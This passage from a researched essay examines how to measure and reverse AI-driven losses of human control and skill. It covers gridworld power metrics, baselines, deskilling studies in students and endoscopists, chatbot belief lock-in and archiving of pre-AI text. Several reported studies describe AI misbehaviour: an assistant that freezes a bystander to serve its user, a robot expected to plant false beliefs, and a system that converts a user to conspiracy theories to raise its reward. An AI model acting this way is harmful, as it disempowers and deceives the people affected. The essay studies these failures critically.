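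Yang and colleagues measure control by how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. They put an AI assistant, the user it served and a bystander on small boards, and compared the trained assistant with one that acted at random. They tried four sets of abilities and two training goals, with 100 random boards for each set of abilities. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's control on 27% to 96% of boards, depending on the combination. Both extremes came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps. It reduced the bystander's control on 96% of boards when it tried to infer and serve the user's goal, and on 27% when it tried to increase the user's general control. Any reduction counted, however small, so these figures measure how common the harm was but not how serious.

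Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to value the user's and the bystander's control equally. On 106 boards where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's control in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. Yang and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity, and say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

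The most ambitious extension is a measure of the power of a whole population. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe it as a compromise between reachability and attainable utility. It estimates how many different goals a person could achieve, allowing for mistakes, habits and expectations about what others will do. In the version they tested, each goal counts by the square of the person's chance of achieving it, so unreliable options count for little:

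effective options = sum over all goals of (chance of success)²

A school leaver who can reliably write her own application essay or get a chatbot to write it has 1 + 1 = 2 effective options. If her chance of managing alone falls to 30%, she has 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. She can still try to write it herself, but that option now adds very little to the measure.

To combine the options of different people into one measure, Heitzig and Potham in effect add up 1 ÷ (effective options) for everyone, and a lower total is better. A person who drops from two options to one raises the total by 0.5. Giving more options to someone else who already has two can't make up for this, because that person contributes only 0.5 to begin with. This protects people's last remaining choices, which a simple average would not.

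There is still little evidence for the method. In five runs on a small board, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way without information about where that person wanted to go. The experiment involved only one person, so it did not test the formula for combining people's scores. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve more of their goals, so a society could score well on this measure while its machines misled its members.

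### Finding a world without AI

Both measures need a baseline, which for essay writing is the same country as it would be without AI. Using the pass rate from before chatbots, which is easy to look up, would attribute every later change to AI, including the effects of phones and a new curriculum. Krakovna and colleagues describe the baseline as what happens by default, whether or not that is good, and leave open how to choose it.

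The default is especially hard to define once people depend on a technology. Lindner and colleagues warn, as Krakovna and colleagues did with the winding road, that inaction can itself be dangerous. Likewise, if the country switched off every chatbot tomorrow, teachers who had used them to plan lessons for ten years would struggle, but their difficulties would show little about a country that had never had chatbots.

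Comparing groups that adopted AI at different times is a better approach. Suppose schools in the north adopted chatbots three years before schools in the south. Over those three years the pass rate fell from 75% to 57% in the north and from 74% to 72% in the south. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

(57 − 75) − (72 − 74) = −16 percentage points

This assumes that both regions would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Researchers can check whether the regions changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but even if they did, they might not have continued to do so.

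The late adopters may also feel the effects of AI before they use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to invest less in skills they think machines will soon take over. If southern schools cut writing lessons for this reason, the comparison understates the loss. Southern pupils might also be disadvantaged by not using AI if universities came to expect applications polished by a chatbot. The south would then be evidence about a region without AI in a country that has it, rather than about a country without AI.

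The comparison fails once adoption is universal. Suppose the south adopts chatbots after the three years, and by the tenth year both regions have a pass rate of 30%. The same calculation gives:

(30 − 75) − (30 − 74) = −1 percentage point

Both regions have lost about 45 points, but the estimated effect has almost vanished because the calculation now compares early adopters with late adopters, who have caught up. No region remains that could be used to estimate what would have happened without adoption.

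The ministry could instead project from the south's record before adoption. A fall of 2 points in three years suggests a fall of about 7 points in ten years, which gives a national baseline of roughly 68%. This projection is reasonable for a while, but becomes less reliable each year as the country changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The ministry could also keep some schools free of chatbots, though pupils would still have them at home.

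### Goals that change with the culture

Measuring attainable utility requires a fixed list of goals, but people learn many of their goals from the culture they grow up in. Pupils who have never struggled through an essay may not see why anyone would want to, and the measured loss would be much smaller using their list of goals than using their grandparents' list.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how much depends on whose goals count. In one example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. It also makes him a believer, who values each later exposure at +100. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero.

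Scoring everything by Bob's first preferences would prevent this, but if he already believed the theories when he started using the system, it would keep showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring under changing preferences and find that each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does nothing. They also note that retelling the story can make the same influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. A formula therefore cannot determine whether Bob has been deceived or educated, or which of these has happened to a generation that stops caring about essays.

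Heitzig and Potham count a wide range of goals that people might have, rather than asking what they currently want. *Be Considerate* and attainable utility can also use many possible goals. Considering many goals helps when preferences are unknown, but somebody still has to decide which ones to list and how finely to divide them.

A more transparent reply is to score the change by the goals of several generations and publish all the results. Suppose surveys identify three goals, and researchers estimate how well school leavers could achieve each one with and without the arrival of AI:

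- Writing an argument unaided falls from 0.7 to 0.3.
- Producing a persuasive document by any means rises from 0.7 to 0.9.
- Judging whether an argument is sound falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

Each generation weights these goals differently. The weights in the table are in the same order as the list.

| Generation | Weights | Losses only | Gains minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.28 |
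| In their thirties | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| School leavers | 0.05, 0.75, 0.2 | 0.06 | +0.09 |

All three generations accept that there were losses, but they disagree about the size of the losses, and school leavers think the gains outweigh them. The average of the last column is about −0.10, which happens to match the view of people in their thirties and hides the other two groups' disagreement about whether the change was bad. Publishing all three rows shows that the dispute is about values, not test results, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should decide.

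People not yet born may have other goals, and no survey can reach them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay, and shows that such an agent should keep a wide range of plausible objectives achievable. By analogy, a country has some reason to keep unaided writing possible because later generations may want it, even if today's school leavers would give it up. The analogy is imperfect because the agent's objective exists from the start, whereas the country's choices will help shape what later generations want.

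### Reporting the losses without a single score

Even a rough baseline is worth comparing against. The hypothetical country's pass rate has fallen by 45 points in ten years, but it is only about 38 points below the estimated rate without AI. A ministry that attributed the whole fall to AI would expect too much from removing chatbots.

Counting lost options is also useful for societies, as long as each lost option is identified. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a general measure of how much an agent can do may not detect when one option replaces another. If an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, it may have as many options as before even though the sushi is gone. Similarly, pupils who can no longer build an argument but have learned to direct a chatbot may have the same number of skills, but a list of what they can no longer do would show the loss.

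A single computed score does not transfer to societies, because it would depend on choices that its readers couldn't see. The reachability of the country's target ranges from 0.03 to 0.91 depending on who acts, and from 0.39 to 0.72 depending on which experts are right about the ministry's chances. The effect on people's goals is negative for two generations and positive for a third generation.

The ministry could instead publish the pass rate, the estimated baseline and the range of probabilities for a return by a named coalition. It could also list the skills that school leavers have lost and gained, with each generation's judgement of them. This table would be much less elegant than a gridworld score, but a teacher who thought the experts were too hopeful could find the figure she disputed and see how much the conclusion depended on it.

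## Evidence on whether AI-driven changes reverse

The education ministry had to use older cases, such as calculators and handwriting, to estimate the odds of a return. Some researchers have tested reversibility more directly by taking AI away from people who had been using it and measuring what happened next. These experiments test for hysteresis on a small scale, because they show whether removing the AI is enough for people to go back to how they were.

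Such experiments cover the reversibility profile only at a budget of about zero, because the researchers withdrew the AI but provided no retraining. They also can't show how likely people are to try to go back, because the researchers made that decision for them.

### Students who lost ChatGPT

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 university students two creative tasks a day for a week. Each day, the students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object and unlimited time to solve a product problem, such as inventing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first day. For the next five days, 31 students had ChatGPT and the other 30 continued alone. On day 7 everyone worked alone again, and about a month later they listed uses for a sponge in one final task.

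On day 6, while still using ChatGPT, the students scored an average of 39.8 for the novelty of their lists, against 14.8 for the control group. On day 7, without it, they scored 17.6 against 13.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Liu and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its baseline. Their results for the final task are less clear, because they report no difference in novelty in the text but a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users in one of the tables. On either reading, the students were no worse at having ideas than the control group after five days with ChatGPT, so they had no lost ability to recover.

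Liu and colleagues also used a language model to score how similar the students' answers were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar answers. The table gives the scores for the task of listing uses.

| Day | ChatGPT available | Control group | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| 6 | Yes, to one group | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
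| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Four-fifths of the gap in similarity closed within a day, though Liu and colleagues emphasise that the similarity persisted. The remaining gap then doubled by day 30, which is odd for a habit that people acquired in five days and had stopped practising. Differences between the objects may explain some of this, since the control group's score ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 over the week. The scores also compare students with one another, not with ChatGPT, so they don't establish that anyone's ideas still resembled ChatGPT's. The experiment is mainly evidence of how long a return takes. Unaided creativity was at its old level within a day, but variety may not have fully recovered within a month.

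*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) looked for a lasting effect of chatbot use on how people write. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays, 18 with a chatbot, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The chatbot users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and had trouble recalling what they had written. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which the chatbot users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used the chatbot. The former chatbot users' brain activity did not fully return to normal.

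That fourth session is the only one after the switch, so the experiment can show at most that a return takes longer than one essay. Lack of practice could also explain the result, because the chatbot users had missed three sessions of writing alone, and a few more essays might close the gap. *Comment on* (2026) objects that the sample was small for the number of comparisons and that the paper gives too little detail for others to reproduce the analysis. It also points out that the paper contradicts itself about the fourth session, reporting in one place that the former chatbot users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group and in another that they quoted them less accurately. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports similar warnings from scientists against reading too much into the experiment.

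### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The evidence from doctors who look for growths in the bowel is better, because they were doing their ordinary work and a missed growth can become cancer. They usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one precancerous growth (adenoma).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop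 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The size of the drop is therefore quite uncertain.

The fall may have happened because the endoscopists had begun to rely on the markers. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions an experiment in which people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when the system was on. But Zhou warns that the patients before and after may have differed in ways the analysis didn't capture, and that the study did not report how long the endoscopists spent looking. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way, and added that seasonal changes could explain some of the fall.

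The endoscopists in the Polish study never stopped using AI permanently and were still using it on other days. The study therefore helps estimate the size of the loss but provides no data on any of the three measures of a return. It doesn't show whether the damage lasts, although it is often taken as evidence that it does.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The endoscopists performed 5,013 examinations in total, and the researchers counted those in which the endoscopist found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

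| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between individual endoscopists, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last. The odds of finding a growth after AI were 1.03 times the odds before it for the inexperienced group (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for the experienced group (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.69, which is outside both intervals, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

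Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may disappear once the AI is gone. Their results fit this idea but don't demonstrate it, because they never tested the Norwegians without AI during the second phase. The Norwegians may have lost nothing. The experienced ones gained nothing from the AI and may have paid little attention to it. The inexperienced ones would probably have improved with practice over the study's roughly two years, which could hide a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

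With those reservations, this is the best evidence so far on how likely a return is and how long it takes. On average, examinations after AI took place about four months later than those with AI for the experienced group, and about six months later for the inexperienced group. By then both groups were performing about as well as before AI, without retraining. To find out whether a known loss reverses, a hospital would have to measure unaided performance while AI was in use, as in Poland, then switch the AI off altogether and keep measuring.

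### Words that rose and then fell

Changes in vocabulary are easier to follow across a whole population. Chatbots overuse certain words, most famously "delve". In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) compared word frequencies in some 15 million abstracts with those predicted from earlier trends. In 2024 "delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as expected. From the surplus of such words, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT overuses also became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release.

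Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became markedly rarer in preprint abstracts soon after researchers pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT favours it. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours but which drew less attention, kept becoming more common.

The rise of "delve" began to reverse within months. Reversing it took little effort, because writers could use "examine" instead, a word that everyone in the field already knew. The contrast with "significant" suggests that a change is more likely to reverse if people notice it and mind it.

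The decline of "delve" brought the word back toward its old frequency, but it does not show that people went back to writing abstracts themselves. Authors may have deleted the word from text that a chatbot wrote, or AI companies may have adjusted their models. The decline also makes the remaining machine-written text harder to spot. Speech would be a better test, because someone who stops saying "delve" in conversation has changed a habit and not just edited a draft.

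### A loop between chatbots and their users

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people then learn from chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could permanently entrench false beliefs in a population, based on a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

In the model, a group of users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the risk of a drug. Each user makes observations, which are noisy but right on average, and also listens to the chatbot. The chatbot has formed its view by listening to the users. When it repeats their opinions back to them, they treat this as independent evidence and count their own opinions twice. The chatbot learns from the resulting confidence, and the next round begins. The outcome depends on whether this product is greater than 1:

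number of users × chatbot's trust in each user × each user's trust in the chatbot

A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 users, a chatbot trust of 0.2 and a user trust of 0.04, the product of the three is 0.8, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If user trust rises to 0.06, the product is 1.2, and the group becomes more and more confident in a wrong answer, however much evidence comes in.

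Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it ends if users lose enough trust in the chatbot. Each user keeps a separate tally of their own observations, which the chatbot doesn't affect. If everybody stopped listening to the chatbot, their beliefs would match these tallies in the next round. If they only trusted it somewhat less, so that the product fell below 1, the false confidence would shrink each round until the evidence outweighed it. Real people are unlikely to keep such a tally. Someone who has asked a chatbot about every medical worry for ten years can't easily work out what she would have thought without it.

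In their simulation, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions, summarised them and reported back. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, the group ended up near one extreme. The simulated people received no new evidence and could not stop listening to the authority, so the simulation shows how opinions might converge but not whether they could separate again.

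The real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues sorted the concepts in users' messages into a tree, so that "Buddhism" and "Hinduism" would sit close together and "Buddhism" and "tax law" far apart. They then measured how widely users' concepts were spread across the tree, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They had two predictions:

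- The variety of concepts would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5.
- The trend would turn downward whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure it did so at all three replacements they could test.

They also checked the second prediction on the most active 1% of users, comparing each person with their own earlier messages. The estimated change was negative for all six measures of variety, but it was statistically significant for only two, and the main measure was not one of them.

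Qiu and colleagues describe these results as "partially supporting" their hypothesis, because the first prediction held for one model and failed for the other, while the second was well supported across all users but only moderately within individuals. They add that something else may have changed on the same dates. Even if both predictions had held fully, they would not have shown lock-in, which is a much stronger claim than a loss of variety. Messages can become less varied without containing false beliefs, and nobody tested whether the users would have changed their minds when shown evidence. A downward trend has a direction, as in statistical irreversibility, but it doesn't show how hard the change would be to undo.

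The WildChat study therefore gives no estimate of the cost, time or probability of a return. It did include an accidental withdrawal of GPT-4, which was missing from the site for about four months. Qiu and colleagues adjusted for this gap but did not study it. Comparing the same users' messages before and after the gap might be informative, although they could have switched to GPT-3.5 or used GPT-4 elsewhere during it.

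### Solutions that people pass on

Some cultural changes might persist after the machine that started them is gone. Two experiments tested this by having one generation of players learn from a machine and then letting people teach each other without it.

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people tried to find the best eight-move route through a small network, where each move won or lost points. People tend to avoid a route that begins with a heavy loss, even if it leads to larger gains. The researchers built 1,600 chains of eight players, each of whom watched the previous player's route before choosing their own. In half of the chains, the second player was an algorithm biased toward routes with early losses. The human players did not know whether they were watching a person or an algorithm.

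In networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than expected. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and later players gained nothing. People copied high-scoring routes, but they copied the algorithm's routes less often than human routes with the same score. The algorithm's influence therefore disappeared within two or three handovers, without anyone trying to remove it.

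In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) report a very different result from an experiment with 1,155 people. They formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. The best strategy in this game, too, was to accept early losses. Only one of the 600 players in the all-human populations discovered it. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people learned the strategy and kept it to the last generation. It died out in the other 6.

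The difference probably comes from how people learned. In the 2022 experiment, each player saw one route once and had 15 seconds to enter their own. In the 2025 experiment, players could compare the scores of five earlier players and pick a teacher, and 90% of those who could learn from a machine did so. They also practised the moves and got feedback. *AI-Driven Cultural Evolution*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's plan for the research, predicted that letting people choose their teachers would help later generations keep the unintuitive solutions. A simulation in the 2025 paper is consistent with this, since machines made no lasting difference when learners copied a random predecessor.

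These experiments help estimate how likely a change is to reverse by itself. In the 2025 experiment, 6 of 15 populations (40%) returned to the old strategy within four handovers. With so few populations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%. Neither experiment shows how much effort a deliberate reversal would take, because nobody tried to bring the old strategy back. The "generations" were also very short: a typical player in the 2025 experiment finished in under 14 minutes.

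Both experiments concern things people can do for themselves once they have learned them, like the new moves that professional Go players took from AlphaGo. Many of the changes that worry people instead involve leaving a task to AI. A pupil who has a chatbot write her essays learns nothing she could use without it. If the chatbot were no longer available, she would have to write for herself again, and how well she did would depend on whether she had ever learned how.

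### Why short studies show the easy case

Almost everyone in the withdrawal studies had learned the skill before they started using the AI. The students had been coming up with ideas since childhood, and the Polish endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Taking the AI away from them tests whether they still have the skill, but not whether someone who never had it could acquire it, which would be the main problem a generation later.

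In a hypothetical profession, 1,000 people can work without AI. Each year 25 of them retire, and their replacements have only ever worked with AI. A month after AI arrives, about two of the original workers have left, and a withdrawal study would find hardly any loss. After 35 years, only 125 of the original workers are left. If researchers then tested the most experienced workers, as Budzyń and colleagues did, they might still find that everyone they tested recovered their skills within weeks. A random sample of the profession would show that about seven in eight had never learned to work without AI.

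A month is also only 1/300 of a 25-year generation, and little else changes in that time. When Liu and colleagues took ChatGPT away, the students' university still expected them to think for themselves, and their teachers could still show them how. Over decades, schools drop courses, employers stop asking for the skill, and the people who could teach it retire, so reversing the change takes more effort and is less likely to succeed. The reversals observed so far happened before any of these changes. They are encouraging, and a reason to act early if a change turns out to be harmful, but we can't use them to estimate how likely a reversal would be in 2060.

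There is only early evidence about people who learned alongside AI. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions. These students had skipped some of the learning, so removing the chatbot would not restore it. Early signs in medicine are more encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better than those who had trained without it. But they compared only six people, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

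A study of such trainees could also measure how much effort it takes to restore the skill, which none of this research has done. A hospital could switch off the AI for endoscopists who had never worked without it and record how many supervised examinations each needed to match the detection rate of colleagues who had trained before AI was introduced. If they needed fifty, the skill would be easy to restore as long as there were still supervisors who had it.

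## Preserving records made before generative AI

Once nobody still has a skill, anyone who wants to revive it has to start from what earlier practitioners left behind, such as texts, recordings and objects. Records from before about 2022 are especially useful because people almost certainly made them without a chatbot.

A dated record can establish the state that a reversal would have to restore. Suppose the education ministry in the essay example had kept 1,000 supervised exam scripts from before chatbots reached its schools. Ten years later, it could shuffle them in with new scripts, hide the dates and have examiners mark them all. If 75% of the old scripts still passed and only 30% of the new ones did, the ministry would know that the pupils had changed while the marking standard had stayed the same. Without the old scripts, examiners who had got used to weaker essays might lower the standard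 without noticing.

Records can also make relearning easier and more likely to succeed. The schoolteacher in the fishing village spent a winter on failed attempts because the only evidence was a finished creel. An hour of film of the last weaver at work might have cut that to a few weekends, though film would not capture everything a weaver knows. The revival of the Wampanoag language also depended on old documents. Records do less to increase the chance that anyone tries to relearn a practice. The creel sat in the museum for thirty years while nobody in the village could weave.

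### What makes a record usable

Someone other than the owner has to be able to confirm a record's date. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of web pages, and a site's owner can change that date at any time. A copy in an outside archive is better evidence because the archive notes when it made the copy. The archive can also compute a hash, a short string that changes if even one letter of the file does. If the archive prints the hash in a newspaper in 2026, a reader in 2076 can check whether the file has changed since then.

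A reliable date before 2022 is good evidence that a person wrote a text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran a commercial AI detector on 20,100 web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had copied between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two as AI-generated. Later texts need other evidence. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, suggest cryptographic records of where a file came from. These might show which camera or program produced the file, but not whether the person typing copied a chatbot's answer.

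Several copies protect a record only if they are unlikely to be lost together. If each of three copies has a 10% chance of being lost within fifty years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If all three are on one company's servers, the chance is closer to 10%.

People also need equipment that can read the record. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life on laser discs to mark 900 years since the Domesday Book. By about 2000 hardly anyone had a machine that could play the discs, while the Domesday Book itself, written on parchment, was still legible.

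A file can survive without the material that explains it. Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, observes that the data behind a scholarly article are often kept outside the library, sometimes on a laboratory's own drive, and that AI research tools add more material that is hard to save. A film of a weaver is less useful if nobody recorded which willow she was using or when she cut it.

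Finally, people need the right to use the record. In the Internet Archive's *Introducing the Vanishing Culture Podcast Series*, the book historian Luca Messarra says that copyright law and the shift from owning works to licensing them have made preservation harder. A library can keep a book it bought for centuries, but may lose a licensed one when the licence ends.

### Steel from before the bomb

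Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 that air carried traces of radioactive material. For decades afterwards, builders of very sensitive radiation detectors looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) credits the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald with comparing this steel to data from before 2022. He made the comparison on 5 December 2022, five days after the release of ChatGPT.

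The programmer John Graham-Cumming made a similar comparison and in 2023 set up a website, named after the steel, that lists collections of text and images from before generative AI. The collections include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022 and the Arctic Code Vault. For the vault, the software company GitHub copied its active public code in February 2020, wrote it onto film designed to last for centuries and stored the reels in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. Another collection, wordfreq, records how often words appear in many languages, with data up to 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024 because AI-written text had made counts from the web unreliable.

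The comparison with steel shows why a record's date can matter more than anything visible in it, but text differs from steel in ways that affect what an archive should do. A laboratory can measure steel's radioactivity, but nobody can reliably tell whether a person wrote a given paragraph. Text also isn't used up as steel is. And the air has slowly become cleaner since most countries stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere in 1963, so new steel is now good enough for most detectors, whereas the AI-written share of the web is still growing.

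A collection that ends in 2021 will be of little help to someone in 2060 who wants to know how people wrote or cooked in 2035, so archives also need new material from people who can vouch for how they made it.

### How much of the web AI now writes

Recent estimates vary widely, partly because some cover the whole web and others only new pages. For the Pew study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the Open Pangram detector on 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages soon after publication. Visokay and colleagues studied more than 5 million pages in all languages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. All three counted human-written text that AI had substantially edited.

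| Study | Pages | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, in English | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All, in English | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated after ChatGPT's release, in English | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All, in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All, in English only | August 2026 | 33% |

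The figures for new pages agree fairly well. Those for all English pages do not, even though both teams took their pages from Common Crawl and relied mainly on the same detector. One reason is that a detector misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. A simple correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Open Pangram detected 72% of the AI-written English texts in one benchmark, and it flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for these rates raises Pew's 10% to (10 − 1) ÷ (72 − 1), or about 13%, still far below 33%. The teams also set different cut-offs for calling a page AI-written, and Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages. It isn't clear whether these choices explain the rest of the gap, so the AI share of all English pages could plausibly be from about 13% to 33%.

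The estimates for other languages are even less reliable. Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI-written texts that were not in English, so the correction has to scale up its detections by a large factor. Open Pangram also wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mixed English with another language.

These errors make it unsafe to build a collection of human writing by running a detector on today's web. At the cut-off Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages. If a third of English pages now contain AI text and the detector catches 72% of them, about one in eight pages that pass would still contain it. An archive's date stamp from 2021 is much better evidence that a person wrote the page.

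AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues put it at about 6% of pages on American government and university domains, compared with almost 30% on .com domains. It ranged from 12% on the most heavily linked sites to 28% on the least linked ones, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages. A website for the Saturday creel class would be in the least linked group. It is therefore already harder to tell what people wrote themselves about ordinary local life.

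### Model collapse

AI companies also have reason to want older text, since it can help them avoid model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when developers train each new generation of a model on more and more AI-generated data. Rare content tends to disappear from the models' output first.

Suppose a dialect word makes up one word in every 1,000. A simple model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words, then generates 1,000 words from which the next model learns. The word has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of being missing from the first sample, in which case the model will never generate it and no later model in the chain can learn it. If each sample also includes 100 words of fresh human text, a lost word has about a 10% chance of reappearing in each generation. Real models learn from far more text,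 but some of what they have to learn is also far rarer than this word.

The reviewers write that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That may be true of the model, but developers who kept the original text could train a new one. Collapse is therefore much easier to reverse for someone with a good archive.

*Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and another that drift stays within limits if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it. Both proofs can hold because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The survey notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that adding synthetic text to the original human text cannot make models better from one round to the next.

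*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) proves how much fresh human data a simplified training process needs to remain stable. It also shows that an earlier minimum could be meaningless for models that choose among very many possible outputs. The paper notes that developers now routinely train on synthetic data and that chatbots have kept improving. The gradual loss of rare words and customs, which a general test of a model's ability might not detect, is therefore a stronger reason to keep old text than total collapse.

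### Vanished pages and blocked crawlers

Much of the web disappears without anyone deciding that it should. *When Online Content Disappears*, a 2024 Pew Research Center study, found that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone ten years later, and that 8% of pages from 2023 were gone by October of that year. If pages kept vanishing at 8% a year, 57% would be gone after ten years rather than 38%, so the risk seems to be highest when a page is new. An archive that waits a few years to see what is important will miss a good deal. The study's sample came from Common Crawl, a web archive, so it excludes pages that no archive ever copied.

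Even pages that stay online can change. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that an archived copy is often the only reliable record of how a newspaper first published a story. In October 2026, many old articles disappeared from the feminist website Jezebel. *Who Owns a Newsroom's Memory?* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a Mother Jones report that some came back within days, often without the writer's name. The Washington Post put the number removed at more than 100, while the editor of a sister site, Splinter, thought the two sites had lost at least 1,000 together. The sites' owner disputes parts of the account. An article restored without its author's name is a less useful record because readers have lost one way to check who wrote it.

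Some newspapers have begun to keep web archives out. In January 2026, the journalism news site Nieman Lab checked a list of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages. No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened.

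The 241 blocking sites mostly reflect one company's policy. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, USA Today Co. owned 87% of the blocking sites and 18% of the whole list. Both percentages come to about 210 sites, so nearly all of the company's newspapers were blocking the archive, compared with about 3% of the other sites on the list. Nieman Lab later put the company's share of the blocking sites at about 80%, which would raise the rate among the other sites to about 5%.

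Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, updated the count for Nieman Lab in May and found 382 blocking sites, 342 of them local. The total is 141 higher than four months earlier, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the update also looked for additional crawlers and checked sites that were not on the original list. Several other large owners of local newspapers, including McClatchy and Tribune Publishing, now restrict archiving.

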